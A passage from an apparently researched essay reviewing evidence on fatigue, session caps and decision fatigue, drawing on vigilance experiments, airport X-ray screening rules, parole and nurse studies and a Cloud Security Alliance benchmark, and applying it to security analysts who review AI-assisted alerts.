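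Sawyer and colleagues conclude that 30-minute shifts should help, but their experiment didn't test this, as nobody took a break or handed over to someone else. The benefit would have been modest even on favourable assumptions. If a fresh watcher had taken over after 30 minutes and caught 80 percent of the remaining attacks, average detection over the 40 minutes would have risen from 77.6 to about 80.4 percent. The benefit could be greater in a longer watch if detection kept falling, but the experiment was too short to show whether it would.

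The pace of updates affected detection more than time on the task did. People caught 88.8 percent of attacks at the slower rate and 66.5 percent at the faster one, a difference twice as large as the decline over the session. In trial runs with 24 or more updates a minute, people couldn't do the task effectively. A team whose AI produces findings faster than anyone can check them therefore has reason to slow the flow of findings as well as shorten the session. Each reviewer would then cover less, so the team would have to add reviewers or accept a longer queue.

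Attacks were also harder to catch when they were rare. Sawyer and Peter Hancock found the same effect in a later experiment, *Hacking The Human*, in which people handled 300 simulated emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. The 1 percent condition had three attacks, and the real rate in a SOC may be lower. An attacker could exploit this effect by flooding a network with harmless activity that sets off alerts, a tactic that Sawyer and colleagues call a prevalence denial attack.

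### Longer tests with security staff

*A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) found only three such laboratory tasks, all belonging to the US Air Force. In the earliest, 20 military and civilian cyber defenders watched for three suspicious addresses and for spikes in a traffic graph, and their detection also declined during 40-minute sessions. The reviewers doubt that such results apply to a SOC, because all three tasks fitted on one monitor and needed little security knowledge. Air Force network defenders worked up to 10.5 hours a day with few breaks, so a 40-minute task might have felt like a rest to them.

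The same researchers then built a harder test, described in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023). Twenty-five security staff and trainee analysts monitored three screens for an hour. They watched the left screen for flickering icons that signalled a tampered file, rated alerts by severity on the centre screen, and used the right screen to report any address that had collected too many alerts. Everyone did the test twice, once at maximum difficulty throughout and once with the difficulty starting low and rising. As it rose, events became more frequent, there was more to remember, and the flicker became almost too fast to see.

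Performance fell in the version that grew harder, which Guidetti and colleagues take as evidence that the test measures a vigilance decrement. But difficulty rose with time in that version, so a fresh person starting at minute 55 would also have struggled to see the flicker. In the version that was hard from the start, performance improved for 24 of the 25 participants, so an hour of continuous work was evidently not enough to make it fall. The participants had seen only a demonstration beforehand, so they may have been learning faster than they were tiring.

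*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* also found little change in vigilance over a session, in a task it classes as cognitive rather than sensory. These results make a universal 30-minute session limit hard to defend. A decline that appears when people match strings of numbers may be much smaller when they do varied, skilled work, as analysts often do.

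### Hours or minutes

The gap between five hours and thirty minutes partly reflects the difference between active and passive work. An NSA operator chooses each step and sees the result, whereas Sawyer's volunteers waited for a rare event at a pace set by the computer. Dykstra and Paul also point out that SOC monitoring usually lacks the time pressure of an operation, except when an attack or data breach is discovered. People can also tire without missing anything, as an operator might after five hours, or miss an attack without feeling tired, as a watcher might after 35 minutes.

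A forced break therefore affects the two jobs differently. A colleague can take over a monitoring screen fairly easily. In an active operation, the risk that the target will notice the intruder grows with time, so a break that leaves the connection open could add to it. The penetration tester may do both kinds of work in one day, depending on how much she leaves to her AI tool, so a limit based on either group would suit only part of her work.

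To set a cap from evidence, a team would need to know how the quality of decisions changes over a shift. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on alert triage, defines this loss as

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

where Q(t) is the analyst's accuracy after t hours. Overall accuracy is a poor choice for Q when attacks are rare, however. If one alert in a hundred is real, an analyst who dismisses everything is 99 percent accurate. A team would do better to track missed attacks and false alarms separately, and to compare shifts of different lengths that it had assigned at random.

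Fixed limits also assume that one hour is about as demanding as another. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, propose adjusting the work to the reviewer's circumstances instead. Their example is a submarine technician who watches for cyberattacks alongside other duties. Software would estimate her workload from the vessel's existing data, rating it high if, for instance, the crew was tracking more than 15 nearby vessels or had changed course or speed three times in the past hour. It would then hold back low-value alerts and let the AI handle more of them. The AI's decisions would remain available for audit, and the technician would still have to review a sample so that she didn't come to trust it blindly. Conklin and colleagues call the link between these signals and worse reviewing a hypothesis, which they haven't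 yet shown to be true.

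## Twenty-minute limits for airport X-ray screeners

Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the number of alerts a reviewer receives to her workload. European regulators set a simpler rule for airport X-ray screeners, a 20-minute limit on each session. They haven't set such a limit for people who oversee AI. Researchers have since tested the 20-minute limit on working screeners, so airports offer some of the best evidence on short session caps.

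Airport screeners look at X-ray images of passengers' bags and decide whether each bag may go through or needs a search by hand. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* distinguishes threats, such as guns and explosives, from items that airports restrict for other reasons, such as liquids. Screeners often find forgotten water bottles but almost never find bombs. Objects overlap in the bag, and *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that many look very different in an X-ray image from how they look in reality. At one airport, screeners took less than four seconds per image on average. Triaging security alerts is similar in most of these ways, including that nearly all the alerts are harmless.

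### The rule and its origin

Point 4.1.2.11 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets the limit for cabin bags. A screener "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images", and must then stop reviewing images for at least ten minutes. The same limit covers hold baggage and cargo. It applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow, so a screener at a quiet checkpoint may stay at the monitor for longer.

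Screeners can work during those ten minutes, and usually move to another post to help passengers unpack or search bags by hand. The rule therefore combines a session limit with a change of task, and a SOC could copy it without leaving anyone idle.

The provision doesn't explain why the limit is 20 minutes. Buser (2023), in her doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, calls it a precaution against declining performance. She thinks it probably came from laboratory research on vigilance, which began with Mackworth's clock, but her source is an airport security expert she consulted in 2019. The American limit is 30 minutes, with about an hour between turns at the monitor. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, found the American limit's origin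 just as unclear, though people asked about it often cited the same vigilance research.

Speed and colleagues doubt that vigilance research applies to X-ray screening. The longest signal in the experiments they discuss lasted 1.5 seconds, whereas a screener can stop the belt or reverse it.

### Testing longer sessions

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) examined four months of records from an Australian airport. The airport's software inserted images of weapons into pictures of real bags and logged whether the screener noticed them. In sessions of up to 30 minutes, the hit rate fell only when screeners viewed more than the median of 5.4 images a minute.

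Buser's thesis gives two accounts of how far detection fell. One puts the drop at about two percentage points. In the other, busy screeners caught 94 percent of the inserted weapons at first, 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30. The share missed more than doubled, from 6 to 13 percent, and most of the increase came in the ten minutes beyond the European limit. This would be a decent argument for the rule, at least at busy checkpoints, but the airport's system couldn't record false alarms, so the screeners may have become worse at recognising weapons or only more reluctant to report them.

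Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested the European schedule in a 2020 experiment, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* Seventy-one screeners from a European airport judged X-ray images for an hour. One group had a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked straight through. Each screener completed two sessions, three to five weeks apart. Half of the bags contained a gun, a knife or a homemade bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other.

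In 2023, Buser, Schwaninger, Sauer and Sterchi published a later trial at a working airport. For four months, 22 screeners in a room away from the checkpoint could review images for up to an hour, or stop earlier if they felt tired. Another 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The longer sessions averaged 35 minutes.

| Outcome | Laboratory: one hour, with or without breaks | Airport: up to 60 minutes, or about 20 |
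|---|---|---|
| Threats caught | No significant change over the hour, and no effect of breaks | Steady at low and average workload, falling at high workload; 85.5 percent in the long-session group, 85.7 in the other |
| Bags stopped | False alarms rose at first when threats were common and fell when they were rarer; no effect of breaks | Screeners stopped fewer bags as a session went on; 11.3 percent in the long-session group, 12.0 in the other |
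| Speed | Mostly faster as the hour went on | Faster as a session went on; 3.6 seconds an image in the long-session group, 3.8 in the other |
| Reported distress | Higher without breaks | No significant difference |

In the laboratory, the breaks made people feel better but did not make them more accurate. Similarly, readers of three-dimensional mammograms who had a break during a two-hour session reported less fatigue than those who did not, but both groups were right 87 percent of the time. A manager might still want the breaks, because distress that does no harm in an hour could do harm over months. The laboratory experiment couldn't test that because each screener took part only twice.

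Neither of Buser's studies rules out a small loss of accuracy. The laboratory team acknowledged that it could not have confirmed a two-point drop in the hit rate. Threats were also far more common in the laboratory than in real screening, and missing one had no consequences. At the airport, hit rates varied so much between screeners that the two groups' true rates could have differed by about four points in either direction, according to a rough calculation from the published spread.

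The freedom to stop may also have made performance in the long sessions look better than it was, since a screener who noticed her attention slipping could leave before she missed anything. That bias is probably modest, because screeners recorded ending only 129 of the 1,170 long-group sessions for their own reasons.

The finding about workload has a different weakness. Both airport studies measured workload as the number of images a screener checked per minute, which depends on how much she hurries as well as on the queue. Screeners may have been hurrying carelessly in some of the periods counted as busy. If so, the studies overstate how much slowing the belt would help.

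Differences between screeners explained about five and a half times as much of the variation in hit rate as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined. Of the 15 screeners who answered a survey afterwards, most found it hard to continue after 30 to 40 minutes. On average, they thought 32 minutes was ideal. Buser suggests extending the limit to 30 or 40 minutes and letting each screener decide when to stop after the first 20. She wants trials at other airports first, because hers took place in a quiet room at one site.

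Studies of the vigilance decrement in real working conditions are rare in any profession. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the decrement in Medline, only four of them in such conditions. That count omits Meuter and Lacherez. In breast screening, specialists became faster and more accurate as a session went on. They raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they caught did not change significantly.

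### Saving effort

A common result in these studies is that screeners decide faster and stop fewer bags the longer they work. Ghylin and colleagues (2007) had screeners work for four hours and found that hits, false alarms and response times were lower in the fourth hour than in the first. Sensitivity did not change significantly. Lower sensitivity would normally produce more false alarms, so a stricter criterion for stopping a bag fits these results better.

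Rubinstein (2020) proposed that people doing this kind of inspection change their behaviour to save effort, spending less time on each image and answering "no threat" more readily. Buser thinks her airport results fit this account better than either boredom or depleted attention. If boredom were the cause, screeners should have done worst when few images came, but they did worst when many came. Depleted attention should have slowed them down, but they sped up. She couldn't settle the question because the airport recorded how many bags screeners stopped but not how many of those were harmless.

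In a SOC, the same change would look like improved efficiency. The queue would shorten and fewer false alarms would reach the response team, but any additional missed attacks would go unnoticed.

An automated detector might make this worse. Buser cites earlier research in which people relied more on automation when they were busy. There is little evidence on how long a screener should work with such a detector. Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) gave students an hour of simulated screening, with and without automated support whose level could change. The students either took breaks when they liked or took a five- or ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening. Performance did not differ between the schedules, but students' results are a poor guide to how professionals who do the job every day would perform.

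In a 2015 paper, written before they had results, Speed and colleagues described a plan for a larger test in which about 240 American officers would screen bags for two hours without a break. In some of the images, a detection program had drawn boxes around suspicious areas, and the officers would have to clear these boxes as well as judge the bag. The team planned to measure hits and false alarms for each five-minute interval, which could show when performance begins to decline.

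### The prevalence effect

Screeners have trouble spotting rare threats even when they aren't tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for target objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with ten real attacks, a 30 percent miss rate would mean three missed attacks.

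In the prevalence effect, people who rarely find a target need stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner. Both habits save time and are usually harmless, because there is usually nothing to find.

Buser's laboratory experiment gives a direct reason to doubt that breaks stop screeners from adjusting their criterion to how common threats are. Over about the first 20 minutes, her screeners became readier to report threats when half of the bags contained one and more reluctant when one in eight did. Their criterion then remained stable, and the group with breaks shifted just as the other group did. A ten-minute break doesn't change how common threats are in the bags that follow. Buser had told the screeners beforehand how common threats would be, but they adapted fully only after experiencing the rate. Telling an analyst what share of her queue is real may therefore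 help less than hoped.

The experiment also showed a problem with d′, the usual measure of sensitivity. It came out higher when threats were rarer, even though screeners were deciding faster, and rarity is unlikely to have made them better at the job. The formula for d′ assumes that real and harmless items vary equally in how suspicious they look. In baggage, threats seem to vary more, perhaps because some are obvious and others almost invisible. Another measure allows for that:

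dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence from harmless items divided by the spread from real ones. When s is 1, dₐ equals d′. Buser estimated s at 0.65, assuming that prevalence changes the criterion but not sensitivity. Other researchers have estimated it at about 0.6, some using different methods.

Choosing d′ or dₐ can change how a reviewer is assessed. In the invented queue, the fresh reviewer caught 90 percent of attacks with 10 percent false alarms, and the tired, reluctant one caught 75 percent with 3 percent. Both had a d′ of 2.56, but with s at 0.65, dₐ is about 2.51 for the fresh reviewer and 2.25 for the tired one. A SOC whose attacks range from blatant to nearly invisible could conclude from d′ that a reviewer had only become more cautious when she had also become worse at telling real alerts from false ones.

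### Inserted test threats

Airports counter the prevalence effect by making threats appear more often. Threat image projection (TIP), the software behind both airport studies, adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to between 1 and 4 percent of bag images. If one bag in 100,000 held a real bomb, a screener with a 3 percent insertion rate would still see a real or inserted threat in about one in every 33 bags. Screeners also learn immediately whether they were right. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) point out in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that real threats are too rare to provide this feedback.

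Three percent is still low, so TIP probably reduces the effect without removing it. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bouts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback also helped people keep a sound criterion when they returned to rare targets. A security team could put such a bout at the end of a forced break, just before the analyst returns to her queue.

TIP also provides the performance data an employer would need to test whether a session cap works. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners had seen over four years at a European airport. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher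 had nearly one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test.

TIP scores overstate screeners' performance, since screeners caught a larger share of TIP images than of the objects in covert tests. One reason may be that the screeners whom Riz à Porta and colleagues asked found about a third of the TIP images at one airport unrealistic. A screener who learns that a bag contains no test image may assume it contains no threat. Covert tests guard against that assumption and also cover hand searches.

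A SOC that copied TIP would need time to collect enough results. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 test images per screener gave a rough ranking, as long as the images were hard enough, and that scores used in decisions about someone's job needed about 214 on average. If 3 percent of an analyst's alerts were tests and she triaged 100 alerts a day, she would take about seven working weeks to see 100 tests. Comparing her first hour with her last would take longer, because only some of the tests would fall in those hours. A team could make that comparison sooner by pooling its analysts' results.

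The inserted alerts should also go through the AI assistant before the analyst sees them, and the assistant should get some of them wrong. Otherwise the hit rate will mostly measure the assistant's accuracy. Someone must also make sure that a test attack never sets off a real response.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft for much longer stretches than screeners look at images. Britain's scheme for controllers' hours normally limits them to two hours on duty at the radar or in the tower before breaks totalling at least 30 minutes. When traffic is light and intermittent, the limit can rise to four hours, with a longer break afterwards. Similarly, the European limit for screeners does not apply when the flow of images is interrupted.

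In 2016 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, published the *Fatigue Management Guide for Air Traffic Service Providers* with organisations representing the providers and the controllers. Under the guide, national authorities set maximum hours and minimum rest, and providers must still monitor fatigue within those limits. A provider that wants more flexibility can run a fatigue risk management system. The provider then collects data such as controllers' own reports, sleep and actual working hours, changes the roster when the data indicate a problem, and shows the authority that its arrangements are safe.

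A fatigue report or a sleep record may also show that a controller has slept too little, which a session cap does not fix. But people can report less fatigue without making fewer errors, as Buser's laboratory experiment showed for distress. A SOC that adopted such a system would still need test alerts or blind second reviews to know whether its analysts were missing fewer threats.

### What carries over to security alerts

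| Feature | X-ray screener | Air traffic controller | SOC analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on each item | Usually seconds | Continuous attention to several aircraft | Seconds for some alerts, many minutes for others |
| Whether the evidence waits | It does while she stops the belt | It doesn't, because the aircraft keep moving | Usually, though an attacker may go further meanwhile |
| How often something needs action | Real bombs almost never, other prohibited items often | Throughout the shift | Seldom in many queues |
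| Feedback on mistakes | Immediate for test images | Often quick | Late, or none for a dismissed attack |
| Handing over | Simple, between two bags | Needs a briefing on current traffic | Simple between alerts, harder during an investigation |

Airport screening most closely resembles an analyst's quick first pass through an alert queue. The analyst makes one short decision after another, each item stays on the screen until she deals with it, and real threats are rare enough for the prevalence effect to matter. The screening experiments give little support to a strict 20-minute cap, except perhaps when the queue moves fast. They give more support to inserting test alerts and slowing the flow, although nobody in these studies deliberately slowed it to measure the effect.

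Once an analyst opens an investigation, or an attack is under way, her work becomes more like an air traffic controller's. She has to keep track of a changing situation, and whoever relieves her has to piece it together again. A 20-minute cap would also be far too short for some of this work. If each alert took eight minutes to investigate, she would have to hand the third to a colleague halfway through, even if it was the real attack.

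## Judges, nurses and the evidence for decision fatigue

Parole judges and telephone nurses spend several minutes on each case before deciding, so their work resembles alert investigation more than X-ray screening does. They are also the subjects of some of the best-known research on decision fatigue, the claim that making many decisions worsens later ones or pushes them towards the easy default. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of deciding builds up.

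Decision fatigue differs from the vigilance decrement, in which a radar observer can miss a blip after an hour of deciding almost nothing. A nurse on her thirtieth call knows that the caller needs an answer, but she may ask fewer questions and settle for the answer she usually gives.

The easy default varies from job to job. For a judge it may be keeping a prisoner in custody, and for a nurse it may be sending the caller to a doctor. An analyst can close an alert, which is quick, or escalate it, which leaves the decision to someone else. A researcher could call a change in either direction decision fatigue after the fact, so it matters whether she predicted the direction beforehand.

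### The parole judges

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days. Most concerned parole, and the rest concerned changes to the terms of parole or imprisonment. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat. The late-morning break averaged 38 minutes and lunch averaged 57.

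The judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of each session. The share fell to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65 percent after the food break.

Danziger and colleagues thought that tired judges were choosing the easier answer. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long. In a statistical model that included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases predicted the ruling. That would favour pausing after a set number of cases over limiting session length, but the two measures rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate. The breaks also combined rest with food and perhaps a better mood, so it is unclear which of these helped favourable rulings recover.

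### Lawyers and long cases

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected in 2011 that the order of cases was not random. People involved in the hearings, including a judge, told them that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and these prisoners get parole less often. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. But *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) points out that they didn't report whether the decline had become smaller.

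Glöckner's own objection concerns when judges stop for a break. He simulated a judge who never makes a mistake, takes cases in random order and grants 36 percent of requests. Her favourable rulings take longer, as the real ones did, and she won't start a case that would run past the end of a 60-minute session. With five minutes left, she has time for only 12 percent of the cases that deserve a favourable ruling and 46 percent of the others. Among the cases she can still hear, the share she grants is

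(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

Her approval rate drops from 36 to 13 percent even though her judgement hasn't changed. She starts the next session with the long case she put off, which raises the approval rate for that session. If an analyst saved her long investigations for after lunch, her SOC's records would show the same pattern, with quick dismissals before the break and escalations after it.

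The simulation assumes that the judge has some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues maintain that the real judges had none. Glöckner suggests that they could have guessed from the amount of paper or the presence of a lawyer. When he removed all foresight, a drop of about 15 percentage points remained, partly because the original researchers had left out the last 5 percent of cases in each session. He estimates that sensible scheduling could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points, less than the roughly 65 points in the real data. Scheduling also can't easily explain why prisoners did so well at the very start of the day.

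The effect in the parole finding is suspiciously large. Glöckner puts it at 1.96 standard deviations, whereas 23 laboratories that jointly tested mental depletion on 2,142 people found an effect of 0.04, which could have been chance. The implausible size is a good reason to think that something else inflated the effect, but a smaller one could remain. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* therefore goes too far in arguing that the finding should be dismissed because no psychological mechanism could produce an effect so large.

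The finding has nevertheless influenced debates about AI. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects that legal writers use the hungry judge effect to promote automated decision aids even though the effect is doubtful.

### A second set of parole rulings

The best recent evidence for the effect comes from the same setting. Meier, Levav and colleagues collected 804 new rulings from 82 days between 2005 and 2008 for *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (2025). The chance of parole fell from 60 percent to about 30 percent as a session went on, roughly half the drop in the original study. They kept the last cases in each session, which the original study had left out.

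They also tested both objections. Prisoners heard later in a session were less likely to have a lawyer, but the chance of parole declined for prisoners both with and without lawyers. If judges had been putting off long cases, the first cases in a session should have been longer than the last, but they were not noticeably longer. The decline shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers removed the first three or the last three cases.

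Meier and colleagues offer some evidence that the later decisions were worse as well as different. Each place later in the order raised a prisoner's chance of returning to prison by about one percentage point. If the order affected reoffending only through the parole decision, some of the late refusals made prisoners more likely to reoffend.

This makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to scheduling. But two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, and evidence from an independent team using another country's courts would be more persuasive. Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks as a simple remedy, though the judges in their data chose when to stop. They also acknowledge that hunger or low mood could explain the decline as well as fatigue could.

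### Nurses on the telephone

Allan and colleagues studied about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's NHS 24 helpline in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019). The odds that a nurse would send a caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5 percent with each call she had taken since her last break, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023). Over ten calls, the odds would rise by about 70 percent. Her total workload since the start of the shift made no significant difference, so the result supports frequent breaks more than shorter shifts.

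In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more strictly on 1177, a similar Swedish service. They explored 203,100 earlier judgements to find fair comparisons, then wrote down their predictions, rules for excluding calls and standard of proof. A journal accepted this plan in May 2024, before they had access to the new data, so they could not search the results for whichever pattern looked most like fatigue.

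The nurses rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone, on a five-step scale from "wait" to "immediately". Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, because a nurse who can't rule out something serious can play safe without asking more questions. They also predicted that a tired nurse would more often give her personal default, the rating she most often gave for that kind of complaint.

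The second prediction comes from rational inattention theory, an economic account in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. For an analyst who either escalates an alert or closes it, the theory gives

odds of escalating = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × e^(v/λ)

Here p is how often she escalates alerts overall, v is how much better escalating would be in this case, and λ is how much effort it takes her to get information. Suppose she escalates 10 percent of alerts and v is 4 for a real attack. With λ at 1, the odds that she escalates are about 6.1 to 1, so she escalates 86 percent of such attacks. If tiredness doubles λ and p stays the same, she escalates only 45 percent, because she relies more on habit and less on the evidence.

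Andersson and colleagues made two comparisons. The first compared nurses from the morning and afternoon shifts on weekday afternoons, when the shifts overlapped and both groups took calls from the same pool of patients in an almost random order. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls on average, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. The second compared calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, with a busy run of at least five calls on each side. The full data set had 231,076 calls, but far fewer met the criteria for each comparison.

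| Comparison | Outcome | Calls | Difference when more tired (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift and start of shift | Nurse gives her usual rating | 6,158 | Odds 1.07 times as high (0.94 to 1.20) |
| End of shift and start of shift | Urgency rating | 9,648 | 0.05 standard deviations higher (0.00 to 0.10) |
| Before and after a break | Nurse gives her usual rating | 2,779 | Odds 0.91 times as high (0.77 to 1.06) |
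| Before and after a break | Urgency rating | 3,794 | 0.04 standard deviations lower (0.10 lower to 0.02 higher) |

The team had designed the test to detect an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, or odds about 1.5 times as high. That was half the size of an effect some of them had earlier reported among surgeons. All four intervals exclude an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, but they don't exclude a smaller one. At the upper end of the interval for urgency late in a shift, nurses would rate about one call in seven one step more urgent than they would when fresh.

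Andersson and colleagues also calculated that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. The intervals are a better guide than this ratio, because the alternative hypothesis allowed for enormous effects, some larger than the whole urgency scale, which makes the ratio count heavily against a small effect even if it is real. The figure of 22 comes from the late-shift urgency ratings, which leaned in the predicted direction, with an interval that only just includes zero.

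Fatigue may also have differed too little before and after breaks to show an effect. A typical shift had 21 calls and two or three breaks, so a nurse might have gone only a few calls longer without rest in the last five calls before a break than in the first five after it. The researchers inferred the breaks from gaps in the call records, and some gaps may have been paperwork. They also had no measure of whether a rating was right. A tired nurse who rated some callers too high and others too low could leave the average unchanged.

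### Two million clinic visits

Some researchers still regard decision fatigue as well established. Lawrie, Powell and colleagues write in *Lengthy shifts and decision fatigue in out-of-hours primary care* (2025) that it has appeared repeatedly in large observational studies. One of the largest, *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026), covers two million visits to 317 doctors in Israeli army clinics. The doctors gave sick leave in 12.4 percent of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0 percent at 4 p.m. Exemptions from particular duties fell through the morning, rose after lunch and fell again.

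With two million visits, chance is an unlikely explanation, but patients seen at eight o'clock may still differ from those seen at four. Soldiers who feel too ill to work may come first thing, and by late afternoon little of the day is left to take off. Gutman and colleagues found no consistent trend in antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections or in X-rays for back pain, which they had chosen to study because earlier research suggested that fatigue affected both decisions.

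Differences by time of day can easily be mistaken for fatigue, as the Swedish records show. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1 percent at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the likely reasons include a different mix of callers and the closing hours of ordinary clinics. When they compared tired and fresh nurses during the same part of the afternoon, they found little difference. Their smaller samples are therefore more informative than Gutman's two million visits for separating the effect of fatigue from that of the time of day.

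### What this means for forced breaks

Andersson and colleagues looked for decision fatigue at about 25 decisions and found no effect as large as the one they considered important, so their study does not support stopping a SOC analyst at that point on the theory that her judgement has worn out. The parole rulings do suggest decision fatigue, but the judges' breaks were long and included a meal, so the rulings are poor evidence for locking an analyst's screen for ten minutes. Breaks of that length also failed to improve accuracy in Buser's laboratory test of X-ray screeners.

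Analysts may still need breaks. The Swedish nurses had lunch and one or two shorter rests during a normal shift, which may have helped keep their decisions steady. Andersson and colleagues also accept that there are good reasons to reduce fatigue for the workers' own sake. The evidence is weak for the narrower claim that a break after a certain number of decisions restores judgement that those decisions had used up.

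A SOC with overlapping shifts could run its own version of the Swedish test. During the overlap, it would assign alerts at random to outgoing and incoming analysts and count how often each analyst gave their usual verdict for that type of alert. It could also plant attacks to check whether the outgoing analysts missed more. To test a forced break, the team would have to assign breaks at random, which nobody did in these studies of judges, nurses and doctors.

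None of this evidence measures the effects of sleep loss. Andersson and colleagues compared nurses at the same time of day so that sleepiness would be roughly equal in both groups.

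## Security analysts working with an AI assistant

The judges, nurses and doctors in those studies reached their own decisions from what they had heard or read. An analyst with an AI assistant often starts from a verdict the software has drafted, so tiredness could affect how well she checks that verdict as well as how well she investigates. One widely promoted claim, from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and research, is that an assistant protects analysts from fatigue. *Beyond the Hype*, the CSA's October 2025 benchmark, compared analysts working with and without an assistant from the company Dropzone AI.

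### The Cloud Security Alliance benchmark

In July and August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 148 people with varying security operations experience to two groups, according to a Cloud Security Alliance press release (2025). One group used Dropzone's assistant. The other used Amazon's and Microsoft's ordinary monitoring tools, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

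All participants investigated the same two alerts, both of which had been escalated after a first screening. One concerned access to files in Amazon's S3 storage, and the other concerned failed logins to Microsoft Entra, which manages user accounts. Participants wrote up their steps and decided whether each case needed further action.

Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) bases its completeness score on seven criteria, which the researchers drew from ideal responses written by experts. Participants received credit for a criterion only if they clearly addressed it, with no partial credit. The score therefore depends on what people wrote down as well as what they checked.

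| Measure | Manual group, first alert to second | Assisted group, first alert to second |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion | 68% to 63% | 97% to 85% |
| Completeness | Fell 29% | Fell 16% |
| Length of written steps | Fell 27% | Rose 7% |
| Length of conclusions | Fell 20% | Fell 14% |

The assisted group also worked 45 percent faster on the first alert and 61 percent faster on the second.

The published accuracy figures conflict. Virtualization Review gives the manual group 86 and 81 percent, which would reduce the assistant's advantage from 29 and 22 percentage points to 11 and 4. In both versions, the manual group's accuracy falls by five points between the alerts.

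### Does the assistant halve fatigue?

The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that the assistant halved the loss of thoroughness and that its users were more resistant to fatigue. But the assisted group's accuracy fell by 12 points, more than twice the manual group's drop. If a drop in performance between the alerts measures fatigue, the assisted group showed less fatigue in thoroughness but more in accuracy.

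The simplest alternative explanation is that the alerts differed in difficulty. In its accounts, the CSA calls the S3 alert the first scenario and the Entra alert the second, and doesn't mention rotating the order. If everyone took them in that order, a harder second alert would look just like tiredness. People may also have written less the second time because they had learned how much the exercise required, or had lost interest.

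The smaller drop in the assisted group could occur even if both groups tired equally. Suppose an unassisted analyst meets five criteria on the first alert and 29 percent fewer on the second. An assisted analyst meets six on the first alert, three of them through material the assistant always supplies. If the three she meets herself also fall by 29 percent, her total drops from 6 to about 5.1, or 15 percent, which is close to the reported 16 percent. Her report is still more complete, but she may need a break as much as the unassisted analyst does.

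Two investigations are also too few to test endurance well. In Guidetti's simulated security work, performance did not fall over an hour of continuous work when the difficulty stayed constant. The CSA's three subjective measures covered difficulty, confidence and attitudes to AI, but not tiredness, and no group rested between the alerts. The assisted analysts finished the first alert sooner, so they had done less work before the second. If that explains part of their smaller drop, a shorter session might have the same effect without an assistant.

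Dropzone had a commercial interest in the result. The CSA says Dropzone, a corporate member, supported the project but had no influence on its content, and that CSA analysts interpreted the data. Dropzone AI (2025) describes the study as both independent and done in partnership with the CSA. Random assignment still makes the comparison of speed and accuracy useful. The fatigue claim is weaker because it relies on comparing two different alerts.

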